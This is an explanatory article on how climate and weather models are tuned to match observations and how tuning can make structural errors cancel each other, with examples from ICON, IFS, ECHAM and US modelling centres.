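# Compensating errors in climate and weather models tuned to match observations

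## What a climate model is and why it has to be tuned

A climate model is a computer program that uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land surface change over years to centuries. Scientists use climate models to work out why the climate has changed and how much further it may change, and similar programs produce the daily weather forecast. All of these programs contain numbers whose correct values are poorly known, so developers adjust these numbers until the output agrees with selected observations. This adjustment, called tuning, can make two separate faults in a model offset each other, so that the output looks right even though the model represents the underlying processes wrongly. Such faults are called compensating errors, and they make a good match with observations weaker evidence for a model than it seems.

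### Grid cells and the laws of motion

The program divides the atmosphere into columns standing on the Earth's surface and cuts each column into layers. It divides the ocean the same way, from the surface down. The resulting boxes are called grid cells. In a global model they are typically 25 to 300 km wide, according to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), a review by fifteen modellers. With cells 100 km wide, the planet needs about 51,000 columns. For each cell, the program stores a single value for each quantity, such as temperature, humidity and wind in each direction, as if the air inside were uniform.

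The model then advances in short time steps. At each step it applies the equations of motion for a fluid (Newton's laws, together with the conservation of mass and energy) to calculate how much air, heat and moisture moves between neighbouring cells, and it updates the stored values. Trade winds, storm tracks and ocean currents result from this calculation rather than being prescribed. The physics in this part of the model is well established.

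Finer cells would leave less to guesswork, but they need much more computing time. *nextGEMS* (Segura, Pedruzo-Bagazgoitia and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that ran two global models with cells of roughly 10 km or less. One of them, the research model ICON, simulated 550 days per day of computing with 10 km cells, but only 80 with 5 km cells on the same number of processors. At the slower rate, simulating a century takes about fifteen months. Most climate models therefore use much coarser cells. *Multi-year simulations at kilometre scale with the Integrated Forecasting System* (Rackow, Pedruzo-Bagazgoitia and colleagues, 2025) puts the current standard at 50 to 100 km.

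### Clouds smaller than a cell

A fair-weather cumulus cloud is usually less than a kilometre across. A grid cell 100 km wide can contain thousands of them, but the model has one humidity value for all that air. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so modellers cannot leave them out. They therefore add a parameterization, a simplified formula that uses the quantities stored on the grid to estimate the combined effect of processes too small for it.

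For cloud cover, the simplest kind of formula starts from relative humidity H, the water vapour in the air as a fraction of the most that the air can hold. If the air in a cell were truly uniform, cloud would form only at H = 1. Real air is patchy, so parts of it reach saturation while the average is still below. A long-used formula that goes back to the meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist puts the cloudy fraction of the cell at

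C = 1 − √[(1 − H) / (1 − Hc)]

when H exceeds a critical humidity Hc, and at zero otherwise. Take a cell with an average humidity of 0.9. If Hc is 0.8, clouds cover 29% of it; if Hc is 0.7, they cover 42%. The critical humidity is a parameter, an adjustable number inside a parameterization. No instrument measures it directly, because it stands for the patchiness of the air in a box that exists only in the model. More elaborate schemes derive the cloud fraction from a description of the plumes of warm, moist air that feed cumulus clouds, and these bring in parameters of their own, such as the rate at which a plume mixes with the air around it.

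A fine grid doesn't remove the problem either. The version of ICON that Segura and colleagues describe has no formula for cloud fraction. But real clouds are still uneven within a 10 km cell, and uneven clouds reflect less sunlight than uniform ones holding the same amount of water. The developers correct for this by multiplying the liquid cloud water by a factor between about 0.4 and 0.8 before the program computes the reflection. They chose the two limits and the curve between them by tuning.

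Hourdin and colleagues define tuning as choosing parameter values that make the distance between a model's output and selected observations (or theory) small or at least acceptable. Each observed quantity that the modellers try to match is a target. Tuning is also called "calibration", but some climate modellers avoid that word because they know that adjusting parameters also compensates for defects in the formulas themselves. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017) point out in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* that modellers can adjust the parameters because the approximations are uncertain.

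### Why an untuned model drifts

The most important target is the radiation balance, the difference between the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and the heat that it emits to space. About 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe and the year. The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² and sends nearly the same amount back out as heat. The small remainder mostly warms the ocean. Hourdin and colleagues estimate this remainder at about 0.5 W/m², while the satellite data that Segura and colleagues use give 1.46 W/m² for 2020 to 2023.

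If a model's clouds reflect slightly too little sunlight, the simulated planet absorbs more energy than it emits. Heat collects in the ocean, and the surface warms until the extra emission closes the gap, which leaves the model at a different temperature from the Earth's. According to Hourdin and colleagues, a change of 1 W/m² in the energy balance typically shifts the global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K, which is comparable to all the warming of the twentieth century. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m² overall, and observations determine that figure only to within several W/m², so 1 W/m² is a small error for a cloud formula. Nobody can derive cloud parameters from theory or measurements accurately enough to keep a model's temperature realistic, so modellers have to work backwards, adjusting the parameters until the energy balance is right.

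*Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) gives a recent example of an untuned model. Researchers put a cloud cover equation derived from data into a version of ICON. In the first day-long runs, the model produced far too much cloud, which distorted its sunlight budget. An automatic procedure then adjusted the parameters over 741 one-day runs, followed by about 30 runs each of a week, a month and a year. After tuning, the radiation balance was within the range of other current models.

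Drift can also come from programming errors, which tuning should not be used to offset. Early in the nextGEMS project, such errors caused both models to lose or gain energy. In ICON, an imbalance of about −4 W/m² in the atmosphere's energy budget cooled the surface by about 2 K. In the other model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a leak in the water budget was associated with an energy imbalance of 6.4 W/m². The IFS developers reduced the imbalance to less than 1 W/m², but the model still warmed by around 1 K per year. The temperature held steady over a five-year run only after they also revised the clouds so that they reflected about 5 W/m² more sunlight and let about 3 W/m² less heat escape.

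This precision matters because modellers typically use climate models to impose a forcing, a change in the radiation balance from outside, and see how the simulated climate responds. One standard measure of the response is climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide doubles. The warming force of greenhouse gases is fairly well known. Aerosols, fine airborne particles from sources such as smoke and industry, mostly cool the climate, partly by changing clouds, but by an uncertain amount. Hourdin and colleagues cite an estimate that the total forcing since pre-industrial times was around 1.7 W/m² in 2003. A spurious imbalance of 4 W/m² in a model would obscure the effect of a forcing that small.

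In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres run experiments under a common protocol. The rounds CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 supply much of the material for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Before imposing any forcing, each centre runs its model with constant pre-industrial conditions to check that the simulated climate remains stable. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, requires this control run to have an average energy imbalance below 0.5 W/m² and a drift below 0.02 W/m² per decade.

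### Errors that no parameter can remove

Tuning can do harm because some of a model's faults, called structural errors, lie in its equations rather than its parameter values. A formula may leave out a process or have the wrong form, and then no choice of parameter values makes it right. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) describes two signs of structural error that can appear when modellers run many versions of one model with different parameter values. If there is one target, the observed value may lie outside the range the versions produce. If there are several, some version may match each one, but no version matches them all. The hybrid version of ICON seems to have had the second problem, because tuning could not easily reconcile the extensive cloud over the Southeast Pacific with an accurate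 radiation balance.

Satellite products have biases, especially for cloud properties, and modellers can mistake these for structural errors in a model. But nobody disputes that every current model has structural errors. Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2024), in *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, start from the premise that no version of a model can agree fully with the historical observations. Modellers still tune these models, which shifts the parameters to the values that best compensate for errors in the equations.

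### What compensating errors are

An exact definition needs a quantity to refer to. Call it Q: the global radiation balance, say, or the rainfall over India in July. Each fault in the model contributes some amount to the error in Q, namely the amount by which Q would change if somebody repaired that fault and touched nothing else. As long as the faults do not interact strongly, the total error is roughly the sum of the contributions:

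total error in Q ≈ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Errors compensate in Q when at least two of these contributions have opposite signs and are each unacceptably large, but the sum is acceptably small. If the ICON developers had never found their energy leak and had instead made the clouds darker until the model absorbed 4 W/m² more sunlight, the surface temperature would have held steady. The cloud error of +4 W/m² would have cancelled the leak of −4 W/m².

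The definition applies to one quantity under one set of conditions. Those darker clouds would balance the leak in the global mean but not in each region, because the clouds and the leak are distributed differently across the globe. Yang and colleagues warn similarly that biases of opposite sign in different regions can produce a reasonable global mean. Two errors that cancel today also need not change by the same amount as the planet warms. Rackow and colleagues argue that decades of tuning have brought coarse climate models close to the historical record, but often through compensating errors that may not work the same way in a warmer climate.

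In *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, a working draft, Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque deliberately produced a compensating error. Most climate models compute sunlight as if it never passed through the sides of clouds, which makes cumulus clouds reflect too little when the sun is low. This is a structural error because the calculation has no term for the sides. They tuned the clouds in a single column of a French atmosphere model to match reference values of sunlight, which they had computed from simulations with cells 25 metres wide. Without the effect of cloud sides, the model reached reasonable values only by making too much cloud. This mechanism disappeared when they tuned to sunlight averaged over the sun's positions instead of to separate values for each position. The experiment shows that tuning alone can turn a radiation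 error into a cloud error, but an idealized column cannot show how large the effect is in a full climate model.

Random errors also cancel, but for a different reason. Two runs of the same model that start from slightly different weather will differ in their warming over a century by roughly 0.1 K. These deviations are independent, so averaging over more runs reduces their effect. Compensating errors are systematic, meaning they are the same in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce them. In a tuned model they cancel because someone chose parameter values that make them cancel.

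When a model has a single wrong parameter, its output visibly disagrees with observations, and correcting the parameter improves the output. But if a second error offsets the first, the same correction makes the output worse. Saravanan (2021) compares this to the Leaning Tower of Pisa, where repairs often had unforeseen consequences that called for further, compensating repairs. Mauritsen and colleagues, who tuned the German model ECHAM, wrote in 2012 that better performance after tuning should generally be expected to come from errors compensating for one another rather than from parameters reaching their true values (passage in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Four*, 2014).

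Intended approximations are harder to separate from compensating errors. To save computing time, the IFS carries out its full radiation calculation only once an hour and on a coarser grid. Its developers know about this shortcut and can measure the resulting error by comparing it with the full calculation. Hourdin and colleagues note, however, that skipping radiation steps can introduce an error of several W/m², whereas the global balance has to be right to a few tenths of a W/m². Tuning offsets this error with an opposite one somewhere in the model's clouds. They regard such compensation as probably unavoidable in current models and even desirable, because a model with the wrong energy balance simulates most other things badly too, but the final parameter values should remain acceptable when one examines the individual processes. This seems right, and it means the objection should be to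 compensation that nobody has measured or documented, rather than to all compensation.

### Weather models

Weather models use the same equations of motion and the same kinds of parameterization as climate models. Global climate models descend from programs written for weather forecasting. The European Centre uses the IFS to produce its operational forecasts on a 9 km grid, and nextGEMS ran it as a climate model. The IFS's developers have also spent years tuning it to make its forecasts accurate.

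Weather models are much better tested than climate models against observations their developers have not already seen. A forecast for next Tuesday can be checked on Tuesday, and a forecasting centre makes new comparisons of this kind every day. A climate model can be checked only against one observed past, which its developers already know, because the future it projects has not been observed yet. But checking forecasts detects only errors that grow within days. The developers of the IFS found its water leak when they ran the model as a climate model at fine resolution, although related faults had existed in earlier, coarser versions without causing evident trouble. The repair also improved the forecasting configuration, and the European Centre adopted it for its operational model.

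## How modelling centres tune a model

Modellers tune a climate model in roughly the order they build it. They first set the parameters of a single formula, then those of a whole component such as the atmosphere or the ocean, and finally those of the coupled model, in which the components exchange heat, water and momentum. In August and September 2014, Hourdin and colleagues, who distinguish these three stages, polled 23 centres that develop coupled models, accepting one answer per centre. All but one reported adjusting parameters to obtain properties such as the right radiation balance. The centres that replied were taking part in a meeting about tuning, so they may approve of it more than the rest of the field does.

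### One formula at a time

Developers usually choose the first parameter values for a new cloud or turbulence formula before running it in a global model. They put the formula into a single-column model, which is one stack of grid cells from the globe, and prescribe the large-scale weather around it. They then compare the result with measurements from a field campaign, or with a simulation of the same patch of air on a grid fine enough to resolve the clouds. The fine simulation can supply quantities that no instrument records. For instance, researchers pick out the rising cumulus plumes in the simulation and calculate directly how fast they mix with the air around them.

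Only 44% of the centres in the 2014 survey used single-column models for tuning. Hourdin and colleagues call such tuning desirable in principle but often difficult, because each process depends strongly on the others and on the large-scale winds. A parameter value that works well in a single column may do badly in the full model.

The people who decide at this stage are mostly specialists in one process, and separate teams may work on their formulas for years. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, working groups of NCAR and university scientists each look after one component of the model. Whoever tunes the model later can change their choices. Schmidt and colleagues report that a simulation often improves when modellers pick a value outside the range that measurements support. The US weather service's modelling centre, NCEP, varied the rates at which its model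 diffuses momentum, moisture and heat to reduce large errors in tropical winds. Modellers disagree about how much weight to give knowledge of the individual process over the behaviour of the whole model. Many centres prefer values that make physical sense and expect this to help in the long run.

### The atmosphere on its own

Modellers do most of the tuning at the second stage, mainly in the atmosphere. They run the atmosphere and land models with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice instead of an ocean model. In the survey, 83% of centres adjusted parameters this way. The runs are short, lasting five to ten years at NCAR and two to ten at the US Department of Energy. Fixing the sea temperatures also makes a radiation imbalance easy to detect. If the model absorbs too much sunlight, the fixed sea temperatures cannot rise to restore the balance, so the surplus at the top of the atmosphere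 lasts for the whole run.

Hourdin and colleagues asked the centres to rate 26 possible targets. Net radiation at the top of the atmosphere ranked first, with 70% calling it decisive, followed by global mean surface temperature at 26%. Centres most often adjusted parameters in cloud microphysics, the formulas for how droplets and ice crystals grow, fall and turn into rain or snow. 65% adjusted these frequently, while 52% did the same for convection and 52% for cloud fraction. Many occasionally changed the reflectivity of snow (79%) or sea ice (57%). Cloud parameters are the natural choice because they are poorly known and have a large effect on the model's results.

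The fall speed of ice crystals is a good example. Several models share a formula for this speed, and modellers multiply its result by an adjustable factor. If they raise the factor, crystals drop out of the clouds sooner and less ice cloud remains. This has two effects on the energy balance:

- Less ice cloud reflects less sunlight, so the planet absorbs more.
- Ice clouds are cold and block heat rising from the warmer air and surface below. With less of them, more heat escapes to space.

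The first effect warms the planet and the second cools it, so the net balance changes only by their difference. Lowering the factor reverses both effects. Hourdin and colleagues ran this test in four model versions from American, German and French centres, with sea temperatures set to observed values. In all four, adjusting the factor could bring absorbed sunlight and emitted heat closer to the observed value of about 240 W/m² each, which they take to be uncertain by 4 W/m². It also changed how both quantities vary with latitude, and therefore the contrast between tropics and poles that drives the winds.

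The model needs an average fall speed for all the ice crystals in a grid cell. Modellers cannot simply measure this average, so they have some freedom to choose it, as they do with the critical humidity. The value they choose is tied to one version of the model. When Hourdin and colleagues repeated the test with more recent versions of the French and American models, the factors chosen for CMIP5 no longer balanced the energy budget exactly.

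Other cloud parameters act mainly on sunlight. Low clouds are nearly as warm as the surface, so making them thicker reflects more sunlight but barely changes the heat that escapes. Something similar seems to have happened in a series of runs with the German atmosphere model ECHAM6, recorded in *ECHAM6 T255L95 tuning experiments ANN*, a working table from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ). In one run the model absorbed 244.83 W/m² of sunlight and emitted 241.90 W/m² of heat, a surplus of 2.93 W/m². In another, with about a tenth more water in its clouds, it absorbed 241.63 W/m² and emitted 241.55 W/m², a surplus of 0.08 W/m². The surplus shrank almost entirely because the model absorbed less sunlight. Both runs covered only three simulated years.

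A centre can also tune a model separately for cloudy and clear skies. NASA's Global Modeling and Assimilation Office (GMAO) adjusts the size of cloud particles and the rate at which cloud water turns into rain so that the contribution of clouds matches satellite measurements. For clear skies, it adjusts humidity and the reflectivity of ice-covered surfaces.

Ocean and land specialists also tune their own components, though fewer centres do this (48% adjusted a standalone ocean model and 39% a standalone land model). They prescribe the weather above the component, as atmosphere modellers prescribe the sea below. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) chooses its ocean mixing parameters so that temperature and salinity in each ocean basin drift as little as possible from observations. NCAR's ocean group checks, among other things, where the Gulf Stream leaves the American coast,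 and its land group checks leaf area, river discharge and soil carbon.

### Putting the parts together

In the coupled model, the sea temperature is free to change, so any leftover imbalance now makes the model drift. How far it drifts depends on how much extra energy the model loses to space for each degree of warming, a quantity called the feedback parameter. If N is the imbalance and λ the size of that extra loss, the temperature changes by about

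ΔT ≈ N / λ

Hourdin and colleagues put λ between 0.6 and 1.8 W/m² per degree in climate models. An imbalance of 1 W/m² should therefore shift the temperature by between 0.6 and 1.7 K, close to the 0.5 to 1.5 K that they report for coupled runs. The same tuning error shifts the temperature more in a model with high climate sensitivity, because its λ is small.

Even a perfectly tuned atmosphere model can have a different energy imbalance once it is coupled to an ocean model, because the ocean develops its own pattern of warm and cold water, and clouds respond to it. The atmosphere model of the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton had an average imbalance of 0.8 W/m² for 1981–2000 with observed sea temperatures and 0.4 W/m² when coupled. GISS obtained 1.25 W/m² for 1996–2005 when the observed sea temperatures varied from year to year, 1.74 W/m² when it used their ten-year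 average with constant forcing, and about 1.0 W/m² in coupled runs. These differences are as large as the imbalance the centres are trying to match. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that tuning the atmosphere to today's imbalance constrains the coupled model less than one might assume.

Centres therefore check the coupled model and, if necessary, adjust it again. In the survey, 74% adjusted parameters in coupled runs with pre-industrial conditions and 39% in coupled runs with present-day conditions. NCAR starts with runs of about a decade. If the long-term imbalance exceeds 0.1 to 0.2 W/m², its scientists retune, usually through small changes to the clouds. If the drift is small, they continue for 50 to 100 years and look at the ocean, the sea ice and El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. They can reduce some faults without changing a parameter value. One version had a persistent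 cold patch and too much sea ice in the Labrador Sea, which the team reduced by routing river water to the coast more accurately.

The ocean adjusts slowly, which limits how much centres can tune a coupled model. Such a model takes hundreds to thousands of simulated years to settle, or weeks to months of real time, according to *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020). For this reason, GISS does not fine-tune the exact global temperature of its coupled model. Like other centres, it simply monitors many quantities, and developers investigate a value only if it strays out of an acceptable range. In *Response to reviewers*, Schmidt explains that developers cannot simply set the global mean temperature of a coupled model to a known value. This is evident in the CMIP5 models, whose pre-industrial temperatures ranged from 12.0 to 14.8 °C,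 although observations determine the true figure to within about half a degree.

Tuning a model to improve one quantity often makes another worse, so modellers have to decide which matters more, and centres make different choices. Centres concerned with European climate may care most about how much heat the North Atlantic carries north, while others may care most about tropical rainfall. For CMIP5, Australian modellers slightly changed a British atmosphere model to reduce errors in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, although this made it perform worse elsewhere. Automatic methods can search for parameter values, but people still have to choose the targets and how much weight to give each one.

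### Several tunings that all work

One target cannot determine eight or ten parameters. A modeller can thin one type of cloud, thicken another and keep the same global radiation balance. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy built two alternative versions of GFDL's model CM3 and describe this freedom in *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*.

*Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) describes how Mauritsen and colleagues balanced the radiation and adjusted the global temperature in the German model MPI-ESM, whose atmosphere is ECHAM. It compares three configurations with different parameter choices. All three were plausible, so the observations did not single out one as right. The team had expected these choices to change the model's climate sensitivity, since earlier studies had found that common tuning parameters affect it, but the effect was smaller than they expected.

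That result did not carry over to the model's next version. After the team corrected several programming errors in the atmosphere component, the estimated climate sensitivity roughly doubled, from 3.5 K to about 7 K, because low tropical clouds dissolved quickly as the planet warmed. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that adjusting a single parameter, the rate at which shallow cumulus clouds mix with the surrounding air, could largely undo the increase. So three similar tunings of one version are weak evidence that parameter choices don't matter in general.

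The later work also describes day-to-day tuning in unusual detail. To test a change, the team ran the atmosphere model twice for ten simulated years, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 K warmer everywhere, and estimated the climate sensitivity from the difference in radiation. Both runs could finish overnight. The team then tried promising versions in the coupled model, where one produced sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land. The parameters that helped with these faults also affected the sensitivity, so the team spent some time looking for a compromise. It found one after identifying another setting that affected sensitivity by forming more low cloud beneath layers of warm air.

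### Six American centres

Schmidt and colleagues compared six US centres in detail. The table shows which energy balance each one aims for and some other results that guide its tuning.

| Centre and model | Pre-industrial balance | Present-day imbalance | Other guides to tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, ACME | Near zero, atmosphere alone | 0.5–1.0 W/m² | Winds, rainfall, sea ice |
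| GFDL, CM3 | Not a tuning target | Below 1.0 W/m² | Regional patterns of radiation and rainfall |
| GISS, ModelE2 | Near zero, atmosphere alone | Not a target | Planet reflects 29–30% of sunlight |
| NCAR, CESM | Near zero, coupled model | 0.5–1.0 W/m² | El Niño, sea ice, ocean circulation |
| GMAO, GEOS-5 | Not applicable | Not a target | Satellite radiation data, forecast scores, tropical cyclones |
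| NCEP, CFS | Not applicable | Not a target | Daily forecast scores, El Niño forecasts |

Centres can tune a model to the pre-industrial or the present-day climate. The climate around 1850 was close to balance, so a model tuned to it should remain stable, but there are hardly any observations from that time to check it against. Satellites observe today's climate well, but it is out of balance and still warming. Centres also disagree about whether to use the warming since 1850 to guide tuning, a dispute that has more to do with aerosols and climate sensitivity than with the routine described here.

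The larger difference is between centres that issue forecasts and those that don't. NCEP develops its seasonal model, CFS, essentially as a weather model. For the first version, it built about ten candidates with different grids and formulas, tested each on a limited set of past cases, and kept the one that best predicted El Niño up to nine months ahead. It then ran that version on more than 20 years of past cases to measure its systematic errors and subtract them from future forecasts. GMAO also uses forecasts, particularly for its finer grids. It reduced the drag of the sea surface on strong winds, partly on the basis of laboratory experiments, and its simulated tropical cyclones improved substantially. It chose some other settings by trial and error, increasing certain kinds of surface drag because this raised the forecast scores.

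GISS has since adopted the method and tested its climate model on 20-day forecasts, with good results for tropical rainfall. Schmidt and colleagues recommend that climate centres use such forecasts more widely. This seems sensible because a short forecast tests fast processes, such as convection, before the slower parts of the model have time to respond.

### Flux adjustment

Early coupled models often drifted so badly that modellers could not use them to study climate change. In the 1980s and 1990s, many centres dealt with this by adding artificial heat and fresh water at the sea surface, which is called flux adjustment or flux correction. Sausen, Barthel and Hasselmann (1988), in *Coupled ocean-atmosphere models with flux correction*, traced the drift to a mismatch between the atmosphere and ocean models. When each runs separately under realistic conditions, the atmosphere model delivers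 different amounts of heat and water from those that would keep the ocean model realistic.

Modellers calculate that mismatch and correct for it artificially. Suppose that at some point in the North Atlantic in January the ocean has to lose 100 W/m² to keep its observed temperature, but the atmosphere model removes only 80. The modellers then remove another 20 W/m² at that point every January. The adjustment varies with place and season, according to the *Flux adjustment* entry in the American Meteorological Society's glossary. The climatologist Syukuro Manabe and his colleagues used the method to start one of the first coupled simulations of gradual global warming. Manabe later compared that simulation with observations in *Interhemispheric Asymmetry in Global Warming* (2017).

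Modellers normally applied the same adjustment in the control run and in the run with extra carbon dioxide, hoping it would cancel out when they subtracted one run from the other. But the adjustment corrects only the state of the surface, and the IPCC's Working Group I cited work in its Third Assessment Report (2001) showing that this need not correct errors in the processes that control the response to warming. Gregory and Mitchell (1997), in *The climate response to CO2 of the Hadley Centre coupled AOGCM*, ran the British model with and without adjustment. They warned that the added fluxes have no physical basis and so make the simulated response less certain.

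As models improved, they gradually stopped needing flux adjustment. NCAR's 1998 Climate System Model simulated 300 years realistically without it, according to LibreTexts' *Coupled Ocean and Atmosphere Models*, and by 2001 some other models could run for centuries without artificial fresh water. Researchers still use flux adjustment to study models. In *Tropical Pacific Climate and ENSO*, Wittenberg, Vecchi and colleagues (2017) used it to keep a model's average sea temperatures and winds near observations, so that they could find the sources of its errors in simulating El Niño.

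One advantage of flux correction, the older method, was that a map of the artificial fluxes showed the size and location of the model's errors. When modellers instead balance the energy budget by changing cloud parameters, the model stays consistent with its own physics, but there is no comparable map of its errors. *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models* raises the question of whether flux correction might work better than today's tuning, which it describes as generally neither documented nor reproducible.

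### What centres write down

CMIP5 did not require centres to document their tuning. The best accounts, where any existed, were in the papers that introduced each model. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers rarely document tuning because they regard it as tinkering that does not merit publication, and because some may fear giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. When a journal editor asked Schmidt and colleagues for access to the six models' code, they supplied links but pointed out that the final code does not show how its developers arrived at it.

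Hourdin and colleagues wanted every centre in CMIP6 to publish a document covering all three stages of tuning, including any parameter the team had struggled with or pushed to its limit. Schmidt and colleagues asked for at least a list of the targets, the quantities that developers only monitored, and any use of historical trends.

In the current round, CMIP7, centres must submit documentation before they can publish their model output. But the draft by Hassell and Levavasseur (2024), *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7*, has no field for tuning. It requires the model's name, version, components, grids and calendar, a short scientific description and at least one publication. Version 1.0, *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025), is also a high-level description that leaves the details to other sources. Anyone who wants to know what a CMIP7 model was tuned to must search the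 cited papers, and may not find the answer there.

Modelling centres can publish fuller records of their tuning. Mauritsen and Roeckner published their working notes, which give the settings and resulting feedback for each experiment, so readers can follow the team's choices in order, including the versions it abandoned.

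## How matching a target makes errors cancel

A modeller who tunes by hand compares each new version of the model with the observations and keeps the changes that bring it closer to them. An automatic method does the same with a cost function, a formula that expresses the mismatch as one number, which a computer then minimizes. The formula makes it easier to see why errors cancel, but the same reasoning applies to tuning by hand.

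### What the score leaves open

For each target k, call the observed value oₖ, the model's value mₖ(θ) and the miss that the modellers would accept σₖ. Here θ stands for the whole list of parameter values. A common cost function adds up the squared misses:

J(θ) = Σₖ [(mₖ(θ) − oₖ) / σₖ]²

A lower J means a better match, and J = 0 means a perfect one. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues instead score each version of their model by the target it matches worst, so an excellent result on one target cannot make up for a poor one on another. Both scores depend only on the targets. When researchers tuned the hybrid version of ICON, the automatic procedure brought the score to zero on day-long runs, but a discrepancy remained. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* explains that this was to be expected, because at that stage they had tuned the parameters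 only for single days.

A model can match its target perfectly with the wrong cloud properties, as an invented example shows. Suppose that clouds cover a fraction C of the Earth and reflect a fraction R of the sunlight that hits them. If nothing else reflects sunlight, the planet sends 340 × C × R W/m² back to space. Let the true values be C = 0.40 and R = 0.30, so that C × R = 0.12 and the clouds reflect about 41 W/m². A model with C = 0.30 and R = 0.40 has too little cloud, and its clouds are too bright, but it reflects the same amount of sunlight. If reflected sunlight is the only target, J is zero for this model. J is also zero for a model with C = 0.24 and R = 0.50, or with C = 0.60 and R = 0.20, and for every other point on the curve C × R = 0.12.

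Real models have many more parameters. Near any given tuning, a small change Δθ in the parameters changes the targets by about

Δm = G Δθ

where G is a table of sensitivities with one row for each target and one column for each parameter. If there are n parameters and a smaller number K of targets, at least n − K independent combinations of changes leave every target where it was. With ten parameters and three targets, there are at least seven such combinations.

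Modellers can check more than three numbers. Developers of the Canadian atmosphere model CanAM4 have more than 20 output fields to check, according to *Uncertainty quantification for computer models with spatial output using calibration-optimal bases* (2018). But if two targets respond to the parameters in nearly the same way, the second adds little constraint. Yang and colleagues, who tuned 34 parameters, warn that different combinations can produce nearly indistinguishable outputs. Each parameter then looks poorly constrained by itself, even if the observations constrain the combination well. In the cloud example, the target rules out almost every pair of values, yet C alone could be anything from 0.12 to 1.

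Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues found a curve of this kind in a real radiation scheme. One parameter controls how closely the cloudy layers line up vertically, and another controls how unevenly water is spread within the clouds. Closer alignment makes the clouds cover less of the ground and reflect less sunlight, while more evenly spread water makes them reflect more. Among the best-scoring versions of the scheme without cloud sides, closer alignment therefore went with more evenly spread water. A more complete scheme that includes cloud sides scored best when its clouds were stacked too compactly and covered less of the sky than those in the reference simulation.

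### How a structural error moves a parameter

Because many combinations have the same score, tuning can select a wrong one. A structural error can cause this. Suppose the model's formula for reflectance is faulty and always gives 0.40, and the modellers can adjust only the cloud cover. They start from the correct cover, also 0.40. The model's clouds then reflect 54 W/m², nearly 14 W/m² too much, so the modellers reduce the cover until the excess is gone. At a cover of 0.30 the model matches the target perfectly, but its cloud cover is now wrong as well as its reflectance.

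For a single parameter, it is possible to calculate how far tuning will move it. Let bₖ be the model's error in target k when the parameter has its realistic value, and gₖ the change in that target per unit of the parameter, both divided by the tolerance σₖ. If the targets respond linearly, J is lowest at a distance

Δθ = − Σ gₖbₖ / Σ gₖ²

from the realistic value. In the example, g is proportional to 0.40 and b to 0.04, so the cover moves by −0.10. The parameter stays at its realistic value only if Σ gₖbₖ is zero, which means that the structural error has nothing in common with the parameter's own effect on the targets.

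More observations do not prevent errors from compensating for each other. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) considers a machine that turns effort x into work y. Its true efficiency β is 0.65, but it loses some work to friction, so y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The model, y = βx, leaves out friction. With unlimited observations between x = 0.1 and x = 4, the best-fitting β is 0.565, and with observations between 2 and 6, it is 0.529. The lower efficiency makes up for the missing friction. For the range from 2 to 6, increasing the number of observations from 11 to 91 reduces the uncertainty from 0.023 to 0.007, but the estimate remains too low, moving from 0.533 to 0.528.

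The fitted line is also wrong outside the range of the data. With β = 0.565, it predicts 3.39 units of work at x = 6, but the real machine delivers 3.00.

In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. When the observations covered only a short, early period, the fitted model gave a peak temperature of 19.4, against a true value of 12.2. With later observations spread over a longer period, it gave 11.9. But the estimated initial heating rate went from 10.6 to 12.8, further from its true value of 10, which a modeller who checked only the peak would have missed.

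Adding a target can expose the conflict. In the cloud example, suppose the modellers also use observations of cloud cover, and accept misses of 2 W/m² in reflected sunlight and 0.04 in cover. J is now lowest at a cover of about 0.31, where the model reflects 1.6 W/m² too much and has 0.09 too little cover. Most of the error still ends up in the clouds because the tolerance on sunlight is tighter. But J can no longer reach zero, so the modellers can tell that something is wrong.

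How much errors compensate depends partly on how detailed the targets are. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, an essay on the climate modelling blog *Metamodel*, argues that compensation gets worse the more a target is averaged. This is often right, because a global mean can match observations even when the regional values are wrong. But in the cumulus experiment by Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues, averaging the target removed the compensation. A scheme that ignores the sides of clouds makes them too bright by around 10 W/m² when the sun is overhead and too dim by about as much when it is low, so averaging over the sun's positions leaves little error to offset. Fewer combinations match a detailed target, but tuning to one can also pass more of a structural error on to the parameters.

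Adjusting the available parameters cannot compensate for some structural errors. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues also gave the scheme without cloud sides correct cloud profiles and adjusted only its cloud-geometry parameters. No parameter values came close enough to the correct sunlight until they raised the tolerance from 3.5 to 9 W/m². Modellers often loosen the tolerance to allow for structural error, but Yang and colleagues found in controlled experiments with their method that this biased the parameters towards compensating for the error.

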